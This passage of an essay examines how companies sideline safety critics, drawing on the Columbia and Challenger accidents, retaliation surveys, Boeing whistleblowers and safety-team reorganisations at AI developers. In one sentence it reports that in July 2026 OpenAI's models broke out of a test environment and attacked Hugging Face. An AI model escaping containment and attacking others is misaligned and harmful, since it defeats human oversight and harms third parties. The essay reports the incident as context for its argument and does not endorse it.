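On this view, how forcefully a critic objects should also make little difference. White asked Austin what it would take to get pictures, and Rocha used the word "beg" in his e-mail, but neither man got the pictures. Engineers at NASA's Langley centre never took their concerns to the shuttle program. They arranged landing simulations after hours and exchanged anxious e-mails, and Ham's team never learned of their worries.

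On this view, new managers should also behave like the old ones while the pressures stay the same. Engineers met the same demand for proof in both accidents, seventeen years apart. After Columbia, NASA put the engineering director on the Mission Management Team and set up ways to record dissent. By 2011, Rocha was warning that managers invited dissenting opinions less often than just after the accident, and that the "Prove it's unsafe" attitude was coming back.

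The case of the engineer who lost her seat on the launch review shows how one might test the view in a single company. Suppose three of the review's ten members have objected to the launch, and the company removes four members. If it chose the four at random, all three objectors would go only one time in thirty, so an outsider who saw all three go would be right to be suspicious. But companies do not choose at random, and if all four people removed were testers, including one who had never objected, much of the suspicion would disappear. The same check is worth making when an AI developer cuts a safety team's resources.

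Some parts of the view, however, do not predict that objectors and silent colleagues will be treated equally. A budget cut would take the engineer's seat whether or not she had objected. But if her colleagues tire of her because they think she is reopening a settled question, she loses influence because she objected, even though nobody means to punish her. Evidence that objectors fare worse than silent colleagues would therefore rule out cuts made without regard to who objected as the whole explanation, but the view would still be hard to refute because a defender could deny any intent to punish.

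### Who is responsible

The most serious objection to this kind of explanation is that it can shield people from blame. Ham asked a few colleagues a question on 22 January, and the request for pictures ended there. An account that begins with the federal budget and thirty years of engineering culture leaves her with little of the blame and everyone else with even less. The board noticed the same problem in NASA's own flight reviews, where every responsible party signed a consensus, an arrangement that it said "renders no one accountable".

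The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) defends its approach on the ground that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process. It says that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions, and argues only that resignations and transfers would not solve NASA's problems by themselves. Responsibility does not depend on malice, either. One can blame Ham for not putting her question to the team analysing the foam without supposing that she bore its members any ill will.

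This reply is good where investigators have had access to the managers' e-mails. A critic at a private company usually has only her manager's word for why she was sidelined, and a dishonest manager would also describe a reprisal as a reshuffle. A manager who wants to be rid of her may not even need to lie, because he can wait for a real budget cut and add her to the list of layoffs.

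## The view that most sidelined critics have lost a legitimate argument

The manager who took the engineer off the launch review may not need to cite a budget cut to justify the decision. He can say that she made her case, that he disagreed, and that the review had other work to do once the company had decided to launch.

### The managers' case

The engineer and her director agree on the one-in-two-hundred figure but disagree about how much risk to accept, so more testing will not settle the dispute and somebody has to decide. If any objector could block a launch, the most cautious person would set the company's policy without having to answer for the consequences of a delay. Overruling the engineer is the director's job, and it implies nothing about her competence or good faith.

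Managers can defend much of what happens after the decision, though less easily than the decision itself. Companies assign staff and money according to what they have decided. A company that concludes a hazard is tolerable has little reason to keep eight people working on it, so the critic who led them may lose five. She will probably feel this as a second blow, although it was part of the original decision. She may also have less to contribute in meetings. Once a review group has decided in March to launch, it spends April working out how, and a member who still thinks the decision was wrong may have little to add.

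Employers also need to trust people with secrets. AI developers guard the internal designs of their models even when they welcome outside scrutiny. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, but its employees were not to share model architectures with them. A safety critic who broke such a rule would give her employer a real reason to act against her. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI cited a breach of trust to defend its dismissal of three safety researchers that October.

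However, trust is a vague reason. A manager may distrust somebody for leaking a document or for repeatedly disagreeing with him. A written rule about documents is easier to check, because an outsider can ask whether the company also enforced it against people who had never criticised anything.

### A year of warnings

Suppose that employees of a large company raise 200 safety warnings a year. Two are correct and grave, and the other 198 are mistaken. A review panel accepts 90% of the correct warnings and rejects 80% of the mistaken ones. In an average year it produces these results:

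| | Correct and grave | Mistaken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1.8 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Overruled | 0.2 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

The panel overrules about 159 critics a year, or 793 over five years. About one of those 793 is right, and the panel misses a grave warning as a result.

Newspapers will probably report that case. In the other 792 cases there was no disaster to report, and the nine grave warnings that the panel accepted in the same period led to repairs that few outsiders noticed. Someone who knew about safety critics only from the news would conclude that companies usually overrule people who turn out to be right.

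The panel could miss fewer grave warnings if it were easier to persuade. Suppose it accepted 99% of the correct warnings but rejected only half of the mistaken ones. It would then miss a grave warning about once in fifty years, but it would act on 99 false alarms a year instead of about 40. An airline might accept that trade-off, but a firm that makes office chairs would not, so managers who prefer the stricter panel are not necessarily careless.

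But the example is much weaker evidence that the panel judges warnings well. The figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that only 1% of warnings are correct. A panel that tossed a coin over each warning would overrule 100 critics a year, 99 of whom would be wrong. A manager therefore cannot show that his reviews are fair by pointing out that most of the critics he overruled were wrong.

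Real warnings are also hard to classify as correct or mistaken. An engineer who correctly warns that a launch has a 1-in-200 chance of failure will look mistaken 199 times out of 200.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably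 made the difference smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and told each person only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the decision scored higher after a success.

Managers have good reason to complain about outcome bias after an accident, because a director who accepted a small risk on good evidence will look reckless and the critic will seem to have foreseen the failure. But most risky launches go well, so outcome bias must help managers far more often than it hurts them. After a safe launch, the director looks wise, the critic looks like a nuisance, and nobody investigates. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into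 policy decisions that turn out well.

They also explain when it is reasonable to judge by results. An outcome is fair evidence about a decision if the decision-maker knew things that the judge cannot see, especially if he has a motive to deceive the judge. The people in these experiments knew the odds of the operation, but outsiders rarely know what a manager had read before he overruled somebody, so they judge by what happened next. A manager should write down his reasoning before the launch if he wants others to judge it instead of his luck.

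### Disagreement about AI risk

At AI developers, critics and managers have disagreed about whether the danger exists. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that many research leaders thought the safety community's focus on a threat to humanity was overhyped. She named Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. They said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work, was decades away, and that AI could help with what they saw as the true existential risks, such as climate change and pandemics.

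A manager who agreed with them in 2024 and moved money from long-term safety research to other work would have been acting on a respectable scientific opinion. In the same article Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said that people there who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He also said that some had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so the same transfer could be described as marginalisation or as a way to continue similar work.

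An article in Lawfare argues that resignations like Kokotajlo's should alarm people, because a researcher who thinks AI risk is deadly serious gives up perhaps the best chance to reduce it by leaving OpenAI, and so would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. The article also offers another explanation, that OpenAI no longer needed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, because it had solved the problem or had realised that it would never build anything so dangerous. The resignations are good evidence that the researchers had lost confidence in OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company had abandoned safety work, because someone who loses an important argument often loses confidence in the people who decided it, whether or not they decided it well.

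Later events have made the sceptics' opinions of 2024 look weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that by September Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, was saying that people should believe insiders who call their models very dangerous. But calling a manager unreasonable in 2024 because of what happened in 2026 would be outcome bias, since that judgement depends on what the manager knew at the time.

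### Merging safety staff into research teams

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Many critics took this as a euphemism for a demotion. Aaron Holmes of The Information thought they had good reason to be sceptical, but several unnamed AI safety experts had told him that separating the team from other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

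The argument is that a separate safety group may not see a model until the researchers have finished it and the company has set a release date, when the group can only ask for a delay. A safety researcher who works beside the people building the model can suggest a change in the first month, when it might take an afternoon. NASA's experience gives this some support. Managers listened to the tile expert who had an office in the shuttle program but not to Rocha's team, although what the expert told them was wrong.

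OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive again in July 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported. An embedded researcher who wants to stop a launch may have to persuade the executive whose job is to finish the model, and if he refuses, his superiors may never hear of her objection.

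Dividing the work can also make it harder for anyone to see how risks add up. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that both sides agreed that separate senior staff handled biological and cyber risks. She added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but worried that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI said that these leaders all reported to its head of safety.

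Musk has taken the argument much further. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, summarises him as saying that safety teams are powerless and exist only to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". One anonymous source is not conclusive, but if safety is everyone's job, it is unclear who would notice if the work were neglected.

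Chen's argument is plausible, but an organisation chart cannot confirm it. A developer that wanted to prove the case for merging could publish a list of launches that embedded safety staff had delayed or changed.

### After the critic has lost

People who worry about sidelining can accept nearly all of the managers' case. Their concern is how the company treats the critic in the months after she loses the argument.

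They would first ask whether anyone recorded the reasons. A dated note saying that the director had read the engineer's report, accepted her figure of one in two hundred and judged it tolerable would take ten minutes to write. It would protect him from being judged in hindsight if the product failed, and nobody could later claim that she had never made her case. Without a note, an honest decision looks like a dishonest one, although a missing note does not prove bad faith, since employers also keep quiet to protect people's privacy. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 says the company gave him its reason only verbally (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

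They would also ask whether the next warning will still be heard. Suppose that the overruled critics in the screening example also lose their seats and staff, and that a quarter of employees with a warning now keep it to themselves. Of the two grave warnings a year, an average of 0.5 never reach the panel, and the panel misses a tenth of the other 1.5. The company now misses 0.65 grave warnings a year instead of 0.2, or about two every three years instead of one every five, even though the panel is as accurate as before. Its members would notice only that they had 50 fewer warnings to read, nearly all of them mistaken, and might well think the process had improved.

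Reviewers can also give a critic a sincere hearing that isn't fair. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside an AI company. If everyone on the launch review will earn a bonus when the product ships, they may sincerely reject the engineer's argument without being impartial.

### Evidence that would separate the three accounts

A critic can lose an argument only if someone has argued with her. Ham never asked the members of Rocha's team whether they needed pictures, so they had no argument to lose, and the by-product account fits Columbia better. If Citigroup's lawyers are right that the bank acted on Bowen's warnings, he won at least part of the argument, so losing it cannot fully explain why he lost his staff.

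One could distinguish a lost argument from retaliation by looking at how much else the critic loses. A manager who is only carrying out a decision might take the engineer off the launch review, but he has no reason to touch her other projects or stop her training. One could also look at what happens to critics who later prove right. If they had only lost an argument, managers should start listening to them again. Someone who follows Alford would expect managers to keep them out, because a critic who has been proved right embarrasses them even more.

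Timing helps to show whether a critic's losses result from a lost argument or from something else, such as a general budget cut. Losses from a lost argument should follow a datable decision and fall mainly on work that the decision made less important. Losses from a general budget cut need not fit either pattern. The two causes are hard to tell apart when a company rejects a warning and cuts its budget in the same month.

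The most useful comparison is probably with people who lost arguments about other matters, such as prices, hiring or packaging. If they are still invited to meetings while people who lost safety arguments are not, losing an argument is not enough to explain the difference. A company could check this from its own meeting invitations, which a manager cannot easily rewrite afterwards.

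## How often critics are sidelined and how often they are dismissed

Companies rarely give outsiders access to records that would show sidelining, such as meeting invitations, so researchers mostly ask workers what happened after they spoke up. The answers vary widely. In a 2013 survey of American employees, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. In a study that recruited whistleblowers through a telephone support line, 69% of those who had reported internally lost their jobs. Both figures may be about right for the people studied, but neither is a good estimate of the risk to an engineer who objects to a launch.

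### Surveys of ordinary employees

The longest-running American survey series comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a non-profit whose research arm has surveyed workers since 1994. According to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers*, 45% of employees in the 2011 round said they had observed misconduct, 65% of those said they had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they then experienced retaliation.

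The 2013 round is the most useful for comparing sidelining with formal sanction. The Ethics Research Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) lists 13 forms of treatment, and the table below shows eight of them. The last column is each figure multiplied by 21%, the share of reporters who experienced any retaliation.

| What the worker said happened | Of those who experienced retaliation | Of all who reported misconduct |
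|---|---|---|
| A supervisor ignored them or began treating them differently | 69% | 14% |
| Other employees ignored them or began treating them differently | 59% | 12% |
| Managers excluded them from decisions and work activity | 54% | 11% |
| They did not get promotions or raises | 47% | 10% |
| They almost lost their job | 38% | 8% |
| The employer cut their hours or pay | 29% | 6% |
| The employer relocated or reassigned them | 28% | 6% |
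| The employer demoted them | 21% | 4% |

In the 2013 list, exclusion from decisions, the category closest to sidelining, was more than twice as common as demotion. A summary by the law firm Littler, apparently of the 2011 round, gives 64% for exclusion and 32% for demotion. Neither summary gives a figure for dismissal. The closest category in the 2013 list is "almost lost job".

The latest round of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) survey, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), covered 2,845 employees of American for-profit companies between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of the observers had reported it. Among those who reported it, 49% perceived retaliation, down from 66% in 2020. ECI calls exclusion the "predominant form" of retaliation. Reporters most often complained that colleagues ignored them, that a supervisor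 ignored them, that a supervisor left them out of decisions or work, that they got unfavourable assignments, and that colleagues were verbally abusive. The rate for each of these five complaints was between 21% and 25%.

Only about 840 people in the sample had reported anything, so a gap of two or three points between forms of retaliation means very little. ECI also does not state whether these percentages refer to everyone who reported or only to those who perceived retaliation. Supervisors left out more than a fifth of those who reported in the first case, and about half that share in the second.

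Retaliation rates of 21% in 2013 and 49% a decade later do not establish a trend, because ECI updated its measures in 2017 (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2021). ECI then reported in the headline of its *Global Workplace Survey* that retaliation had doubled. Published figures for a single year can also differ. In 2021 ECI's chief executive told Corporate Compliance Insights that nearly eight in ten Americans who reported misconduct had experienced retaliation, whereas the 2024 report puts the 2020 figure at 66%. The later report covers only for-profit companies, which may explain part of the difference. Worldwide, the rate was 46% in both the 2020 and 2023 reports, according to Jaeger.

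The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) draws on surveys of random samples of federal employees, with more than 13,000 replies in 1992 and more than 40,000 in 2010. The board asked employees whether they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency in the past year. In 1992, 17.7% said yes, compared with 11.1% in 2010. In both years, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them as the source perceived threats or acts of reprisal.

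Very few of these people were safety critics. In 2010, 4.6% of those who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious case was a substantial danger to public health or safety, while well over half said it was some kind of waste.

### Retaliation at a military base

Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, surveyed the military and civilian staff of a large American base. According to INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, 3,288 of the 9,900 employees responded, and 37% of them had observed wrongdoing in the previous year. People who reported retaliation described these forms of it:

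- a poor performance appraisal (15%)
- tighter scrutiny of their daily work by management (14%)
- verbal harassment or intimidation (12%)
- co-workers who would not socialise with them (11%)
- managers or colleagues withholding information they needed for the job (10%)

The most common form in this list is a mild formal sanction, ahead of both kinds of exclusion. This is possibly because a large military employer appraises staff regularly, which gives an annoyed supervisor a routine opportunity to impose one. But the gap between 15% and 10% is not large, and two thirds of the staff did not respond. The list does not include dismissal. Edirisinghe and colleagues note that American law protects federal employees from dismissal for reporting misconduct, so it may well have been rare at the base.

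### Whistleblowers who lost their jobs

A 1999 study by the sociologist Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found much higher rates. Employers had fired 69% of the internal whistleblowers and about 84% of the external ones, or forced them to resign or retire. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept silent. Rothschild described the sample in an interview with Joshi (2005), *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*. In the early 1990s, Parade magazine printed the free phone number of a support service for whistleblowers. The man who ran it received nearly 1,000 calls and shared the callers' numbers with her.

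A sample of callers to a support line, like Alford's definition of whistleblowing, probably leaves out most workers whose managers welcomed their warnings. The figure also combines dismissals with forced resignations. Some of those who resigned may first have lost their duties and contact with colleagues, and a study that followed them from the start would have recorded that they were sidelined before they left.

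*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who exposed a fraud, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress, or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result. Writers often quote this figure as though it counted only lost jobs. For example, Whistleblower Network News' *Survey Says…Whistleblowers Are The Best at Finding Corporate Fraud* (2008) reported that 82% "were either forced from their position or quit under duress".

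That version leaves out the employees whose duties changed, the group closest to being sidelined. The 82% could consist mostly of dismissals or mostly of altered duties, so it doesn't show which was more common. It also describes at most 40 cases, because employees exposed about 18% of the 216 frauds in the sample.

### What pushes each figure up or down

| Study | Main figure | What pushes it up | What pushes it down |
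|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Research Center, 2013 round | 21% of reporters experienced retaliation | Workers may mistake ordinary decisions for reprisals | No row for dismissal; many reports concern minor matters |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, latest round | 49% of reporters perceived retaliation | The same mistake about motive | The survey reaches only people with a job |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board | About a third of identified reporters | Threats count; reporters nobody identified do not | Former employees are absent |
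| Rehg and colleagues | 15% named a poor appraisal | Some appraisals may have been deserved | Whistleblowers who had left could not answer |
| Rothschild, in Joshi | 69% of internal whistleblowers lost their jobs | People in trouble are likelier to ring a support line | Sidelined people who stayed do not count |
| Dyck and colleagues | 82% lost their jobs or had their duties altered | Every case was a reported fraud at a large company, and the employee's name was public | Little |

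Whom the worker told also matters. According to the Ethics Research Center, 92% of reporters in 2013 first told somebody inside the company, and only 4% of reports went to the government. The workforce surveys therefore mostly describe internal reports, while the people in the fraud study had exposed their employers publicly. Rothschild's figures of 69% and 84% suggest that going outside makes job loss more likely. But 40% of external reporters in the 2013 survey gave past retaliation as a reason for going outside. If the same was true of Rothschild's callers, many had already faced retaliation before they told an outsider, and the gap between her two figures exaggerates the extra risk of going outside.

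All of these studies rely largely on the worker's opinion of why something happened. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board warns that people can miss an event or perceive it inaccurately. Workers usually know when they have been dismissed, though they may be wrong about the reason. Sidelining is harder to notice. An engineer may never learn of a meeting that her manager held without her, or she may mistake an innocent change to the mailing list for a reprisal. Surveys could therefore overcount or undercount sidelining, and it is hard to know which error is larger.

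Some survey questions can also count one case several times because they combine experiencing retaliation with witnessing it. In a global survey by the accounting firm EY, four in ten board members and 16% of employees said that they had faced retaliation for reporting an issue or had seen somebody else suffer for doing so. If a board of ten discussed one such case, all ten members could truthfully say yes.

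The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. In 2013, about 11% of reporters said that managers had excluded them from decisions in retaliation. If 8% of employees who had never reported anything would also say that managers had recently begun leaving them out, reporting would account for only about three points of the 11. If the figure were 2%, reporting would account for about nine. The survey put its retaliation question only to people who had reported something, so it cannot show which figure is nearer the truth. Rothschild's 218 silent observers are the right kind of comparison group, but in the interview she did not say how many of them had lost their jobs.

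### Who is most likely to suffer retaliation

Retaliation is much more common when the accused person is senior. In the 2013 survey, 18% of people who reported wrongdoing experienced retaliation when the main wrongdoer was an ordinary employee, compared with 37% when it was someone in top management. The rate was also higher for continuing misconduct (32%) than for a single incident (20%). Edirisinghe and colleagues likewise found across other studies that retaliation was more extensive when the wrongdoer was powerful, the wrongdoing was serious, or supervisors and co-workers were hostile. The whistleblower's pay and length of service mostly made no significant difference.

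In an article carried by the legal database vLex, Marcia Miceli, one of the military study's researchers, described another study she had co-authored. In that study, whistleblowers were more likely to face retaliation if stopping the wrongdoing would harm the company's performance. Only about 8% of the respondents had experienced retaliation.

An engineer who opposes a launch may be at higher risk of being sidelined or dismissed than the average in a workforce survey, because she is challenging a director's decision and a delay would cost money. But she is not accusing anyone of wrongdoing, which should lower that risk.

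Seniority does not reliably protect a critic. Rehg and colleagues found that men with little power in the organisation suffered more retaliation, but power made no significant difference for women, who perceived more retaliation overall. In the 2013 survey, 52% of the senior leaders who experienced retaliation said their employer had relocated or reassigned them, compared with 26% of those outside management. Senior people have more access and staff to lose, and an employer may find it easier to create a new post for a vice-president than for a clerk.

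The Ethics Research Center puts most weight on company ethics programmes. It reports that 53% of reporters experienced retaliation where none of its six signs of an effective programme was present or employees were unsure, compared with 4% where all six were present. Part of this difference comes from how the programmes are measured, because one of the six signs is that employees can question management without fear, and a worker who has just suffered retaliation is unlikely to say that she can. Outside help seems to protect critics less than one might hope. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a study in which support from government agencies and campaign groups made no significant difference to bullying by co-workers.

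The predictors are some evidence that budget cuts and reshuffles don't explain everything, because cuts made without regard to complaints should not depend on whom a worker complained about. But complaints against senior managers are also harder to win, so the same pattern could appear if many of these workers had simply lost an argument.

All of this research also covers cases rather unlike that of the typical safety critic. Of the 34 studies in the review by Edirisinghe and colleagues, 26 included participants from the United States, and the research focused mostly on ethical misconduct rather than safety or finance. The reviewers discarded 656 of their initial 1,077 papers because the journals were not on a list compiled for business schools. That rule probably excluded many studies from nursing and engineering journals, which one would expect to cover many safety critics.

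### How common sidelining is

The 2013 table does not show how many people were excluded without also being formally sanctioned. Sidelining seems more common than formal sanction in the table, but respondents could choose more than one answer, and a demoted worker has usually lost her place in some meetings too.

In ECI's figures, demotions and cuts in hours or pay add up to 50% of those who experienced retaliation, so at most half suffered either one. The share who were excluded from decisions but suffered neither is between 4%, if all of these people were also among the 54% who were excluded, and 54%, if none were. That is about 1% to 11% of everyone who reported misconduct. The share who faced no formal measure at all could be zero, because ECI's list omits warnings, suspensions and poor appraisals. ECI could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many people selected exclusion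 and none of the formal measures.

Surveys like these miss people who have lost their jobs, so exclusion can only be roughly compared with dismissal. In 2013 about 27% of employees had seen misconduct and reported it. If managers excluded 11% of those, that is about three in every hundred employees. For dismissals to have been as common, employers would have had to fire about three people for reporting misconduct for every hundred still at work, which is hard to believe. Even if only a third of the perceived exclusions were real reprisals, it would take one dismissal for every hundred employees to match them. Exclusion is therefore very probably more common than dismissal among ordinary employees who report misconduct, although some of those excluded will have suffered formal sanctions too.

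This is compatible with the high rates of job loss in Rothschild's study. Most reports are internal and concern fairly ordinary misconduct, and the usual penalty, if there is one, may be a cold supervisor and fewer invitations. Cases that reach support lines and newspapers more often involve a worker who lost her job. It is not possible to tell from these studies how many dismissed workers had first spent a year without duties.

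None of these researchers sampled the staff of AI developers in particular. A safety researcher at a frontier developer has rare skills and could probably find another job more easily than most of the people in these surveys, so she might lose her access and quit before anyone dismissed her. A survey of AI developers' staff would be a better source for their rates than figures from federal agencies or a military base.

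## Whether the criticism caused the treatment: evidence from investigated cases

Unlike a survey researcher, an investigator can question a critic's manager, read the manager's e-mails and find out what happened to everyone else in the department. Few sidelined critics get an investigation, but there are public records of several such cases in spaceflight, aircraft manufacturing and nuclear power.

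### How an investigator tests for cause

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, investigates many complaints of retaliation. Under its manual, investigators must establish that the worker made a protected report, that the employer then took adverse action, that somebody involved in that decision knew or suspected the worker had made the report, and that the report caused the action. Causation is the hardest of these to establish, because few managers state in writing that they removed somebody for complaining.

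Investigators therefore start with timing. A short gap between the report and the treatment counts as evidence, especially if nothing happened in between that would justify the treatment by itself. How much it counts for depends on how often the company moves people anyway. Suppose that managers punish 10 of every 100 engineers who object by taking away duties within a month, and that ordinary reshuffles take duties from 4% of engineers in any month. About 14 of the 100 will lose duties in the month after they object, nearly three quarters of them as punishment. But if the company has just had a disaster and is moving 20% of its engineers a month, about 28 will lose duties, and punishment will explain only a little over a third of the losses. (These figures are invented.)

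Comparing the worker with similar colleagues deals with this problem directly, as Martin's double standard test does. When an employer has transferred a worker, the manual tells investigators to find out which other posts were open at the time and whether comparable co-workers moved too. They also compare how the employer treated the worker before and after the report.

Another test is whether the employer followed its own procedures. If the handbook requires a warning before a suspension and the critic got none, the omission needs an explanation. However, a breach of procedure is only a clue. In one case in a digest of rulings from the U.S. Department of Labor (2008), the important question was whether the employer fired a man for complaining to the environmental regulator or for causing a preventable accident, not whether it had followed its disciplinary procedures.

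Investigators also look for changes in the employer's explanation. A company that cites the budget in March and poor performance in June is harder to believe. But a false reason isn't always a pretext, and under the manual investigators also consider whether the employer sincerely but wrongly believed that the worker had misbehaved.

Documents from before the dispute are often the best evidence, since nobody wrote them with a tribunal in mind. If a January plan already moved an engineer off the launch review and she objected in February, her objection did not cause the move.

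The manual also partly covers the case of a new director who moves a critic based on an old appraisal. If a supervisor recommended the action because of the critic's report, OSHA attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the decision-maker. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.

These tests work better on dismissals than on sidelining, because a manager who leaves a critic off an invitation may give no reason and have no procedure to follow.

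### Boisjoly and McDonald at Morton Thiokol

Six months before Challenger's last flight, Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo predicting "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" if nobody fixed the seals in the shuttle's boosters, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. On the night of 27 January 1986, he and other engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching in the cold. Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) recounts that McDonald, who directed the booster project, was at the Kennedy Space Center to approve or refuse the launch for the company. He refused to sign the authorisation, so Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president, signed it.

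Neither man seems to have lost his duties because of these objections. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly writes that until he testified about the accident, he always prepared and presented his own material, often with complete freedom.

By Boisjoly's account, the trouble began with the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The company's lawyers advised the engineers to answer only yes or no, and Boisjoly, McDonald and their colleague Arnie Thompson ignored this advice. Boisjoly also gave a commission member a packet of internal memos, which upset one of the lawyers, and on 25 February he publicly contradicted his general manager. From mid-March, he writes, the company kept him away from NASA and from most of the work on redesigning the seals, while telling him how important he was to it. It asked him for technical information, which somebody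 else presented to NASA, sometimes with changes he had never seen. He did not realise what was happening until mid-April.

On 2 May the two men told the commission in a closed session that they no longer dealt directly with NASA. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking". Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace business, answered a week later: "We've changed a lot of duties, but we haven't demoted anyone." The company and the engineers therefore agreed that Thiokol had sidelined the two men instead of formally sanctioning them, but disagreed about why.

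The men's duties changed within weeks of their testimony, which suggests that the testimony mattered more than their original objections. But the disaster had come only a month before the testimony, and many other people were changing jobs too. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* shows that the company also moved people who were not its critics. At NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, two officials involved in the launch decision moved to other posts and a third retired early.

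The comparison with colleagues is more damaging to Thiokol. The company had an obvious reason to remove the managers who approved the launch, but not the men who opposed it. Boisjoly says that some people who had kept silent were promoted. Thompson's treatment is harder to explain as simple retaliation, since he opposed the launch and testified, yet Thiokol kept him working on the investigation at Marshall when it sent Boisjoly home. Perhaps the company objected more to the memos and the public contradiction than to dissent itself.

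There is also evidence of hostility. Boisjoly writes that Garrison rebuked him on the evening before the May session for airing the company's dirty laundry, and that Garrison had personally ordered his isolation from NASA. Such an order would nearly prove that the criticism caused the treatment, but Boisjoly does not explain how he learned of it. The company's chairman, Charles Locke, told the Wall Street Journal that things would change after the commission reported, because Thiokol did not pay people "to wander around the country gossiping with people".

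Garrison told two senators that the transfers were not a punishment and that NASA had no part in them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. One of the senators, Donald Riegle, thought the company wanted no "friction points" with its customer. This is probably the best innocent explanation, because Thiokol had to redesign the joint with NASA and the two engineers' testimony had just embarrassed both organisations. But if it is right, the testimony still caused the transfers, even if nobody wished the two men harm.

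More than 30 Democratic senators protested by letter, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Thiokol then announced that it had restored both men. Boisjoly recalls its chief executive complaining that their statements about their jobs had hurt the company more than everything they had disclosed before. By June, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) described McDonald as the engineer leading the redesign. Boisjoly disputes this, saying that McDonald only got his old job back and that the people responsible for the original joint were directing the new one.

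Boisjoly's contact with NASA officially resumed, but he says that people at the company still criticised or ignored him. He stopped work in July 1986, went on extended sick leave, and from January 1987 received disability payments of 60% of his salary. Thiokol never dismissed him. The company admitted the change in duties and announced its reversal, so both are well established, but the motive remains a fairly strong allegation.

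### Barnett and Salehpour at Boeing

John Barnett was a quality manager at the Boeing factory in South Carolina that assembles the 787. He alleged that managers pressed workers to fit substandard parts, that workers left metal shavings near wiring, and that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems failed in tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) upheld part of his complaint in 2017, finding that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. Boeing said it had identified some faulty oxygen bottles but had not installed any on aircraft.

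The FAA's findings concerned Barnett's warnings and do not show why managers treated him badly. Barnett said that they gave him poor appraisals, moved him and blocked his attempts to transfer, until he retired in 2017 because of stress. The New York Times reported in 2019 that a 2014 appraisal had marked him down for reporting violations by e-mail instead of face to face. This is unusually direct evidence that his reports affected his treatment, although a manager might say that he objected to how Barnett made the reports, not to their content.

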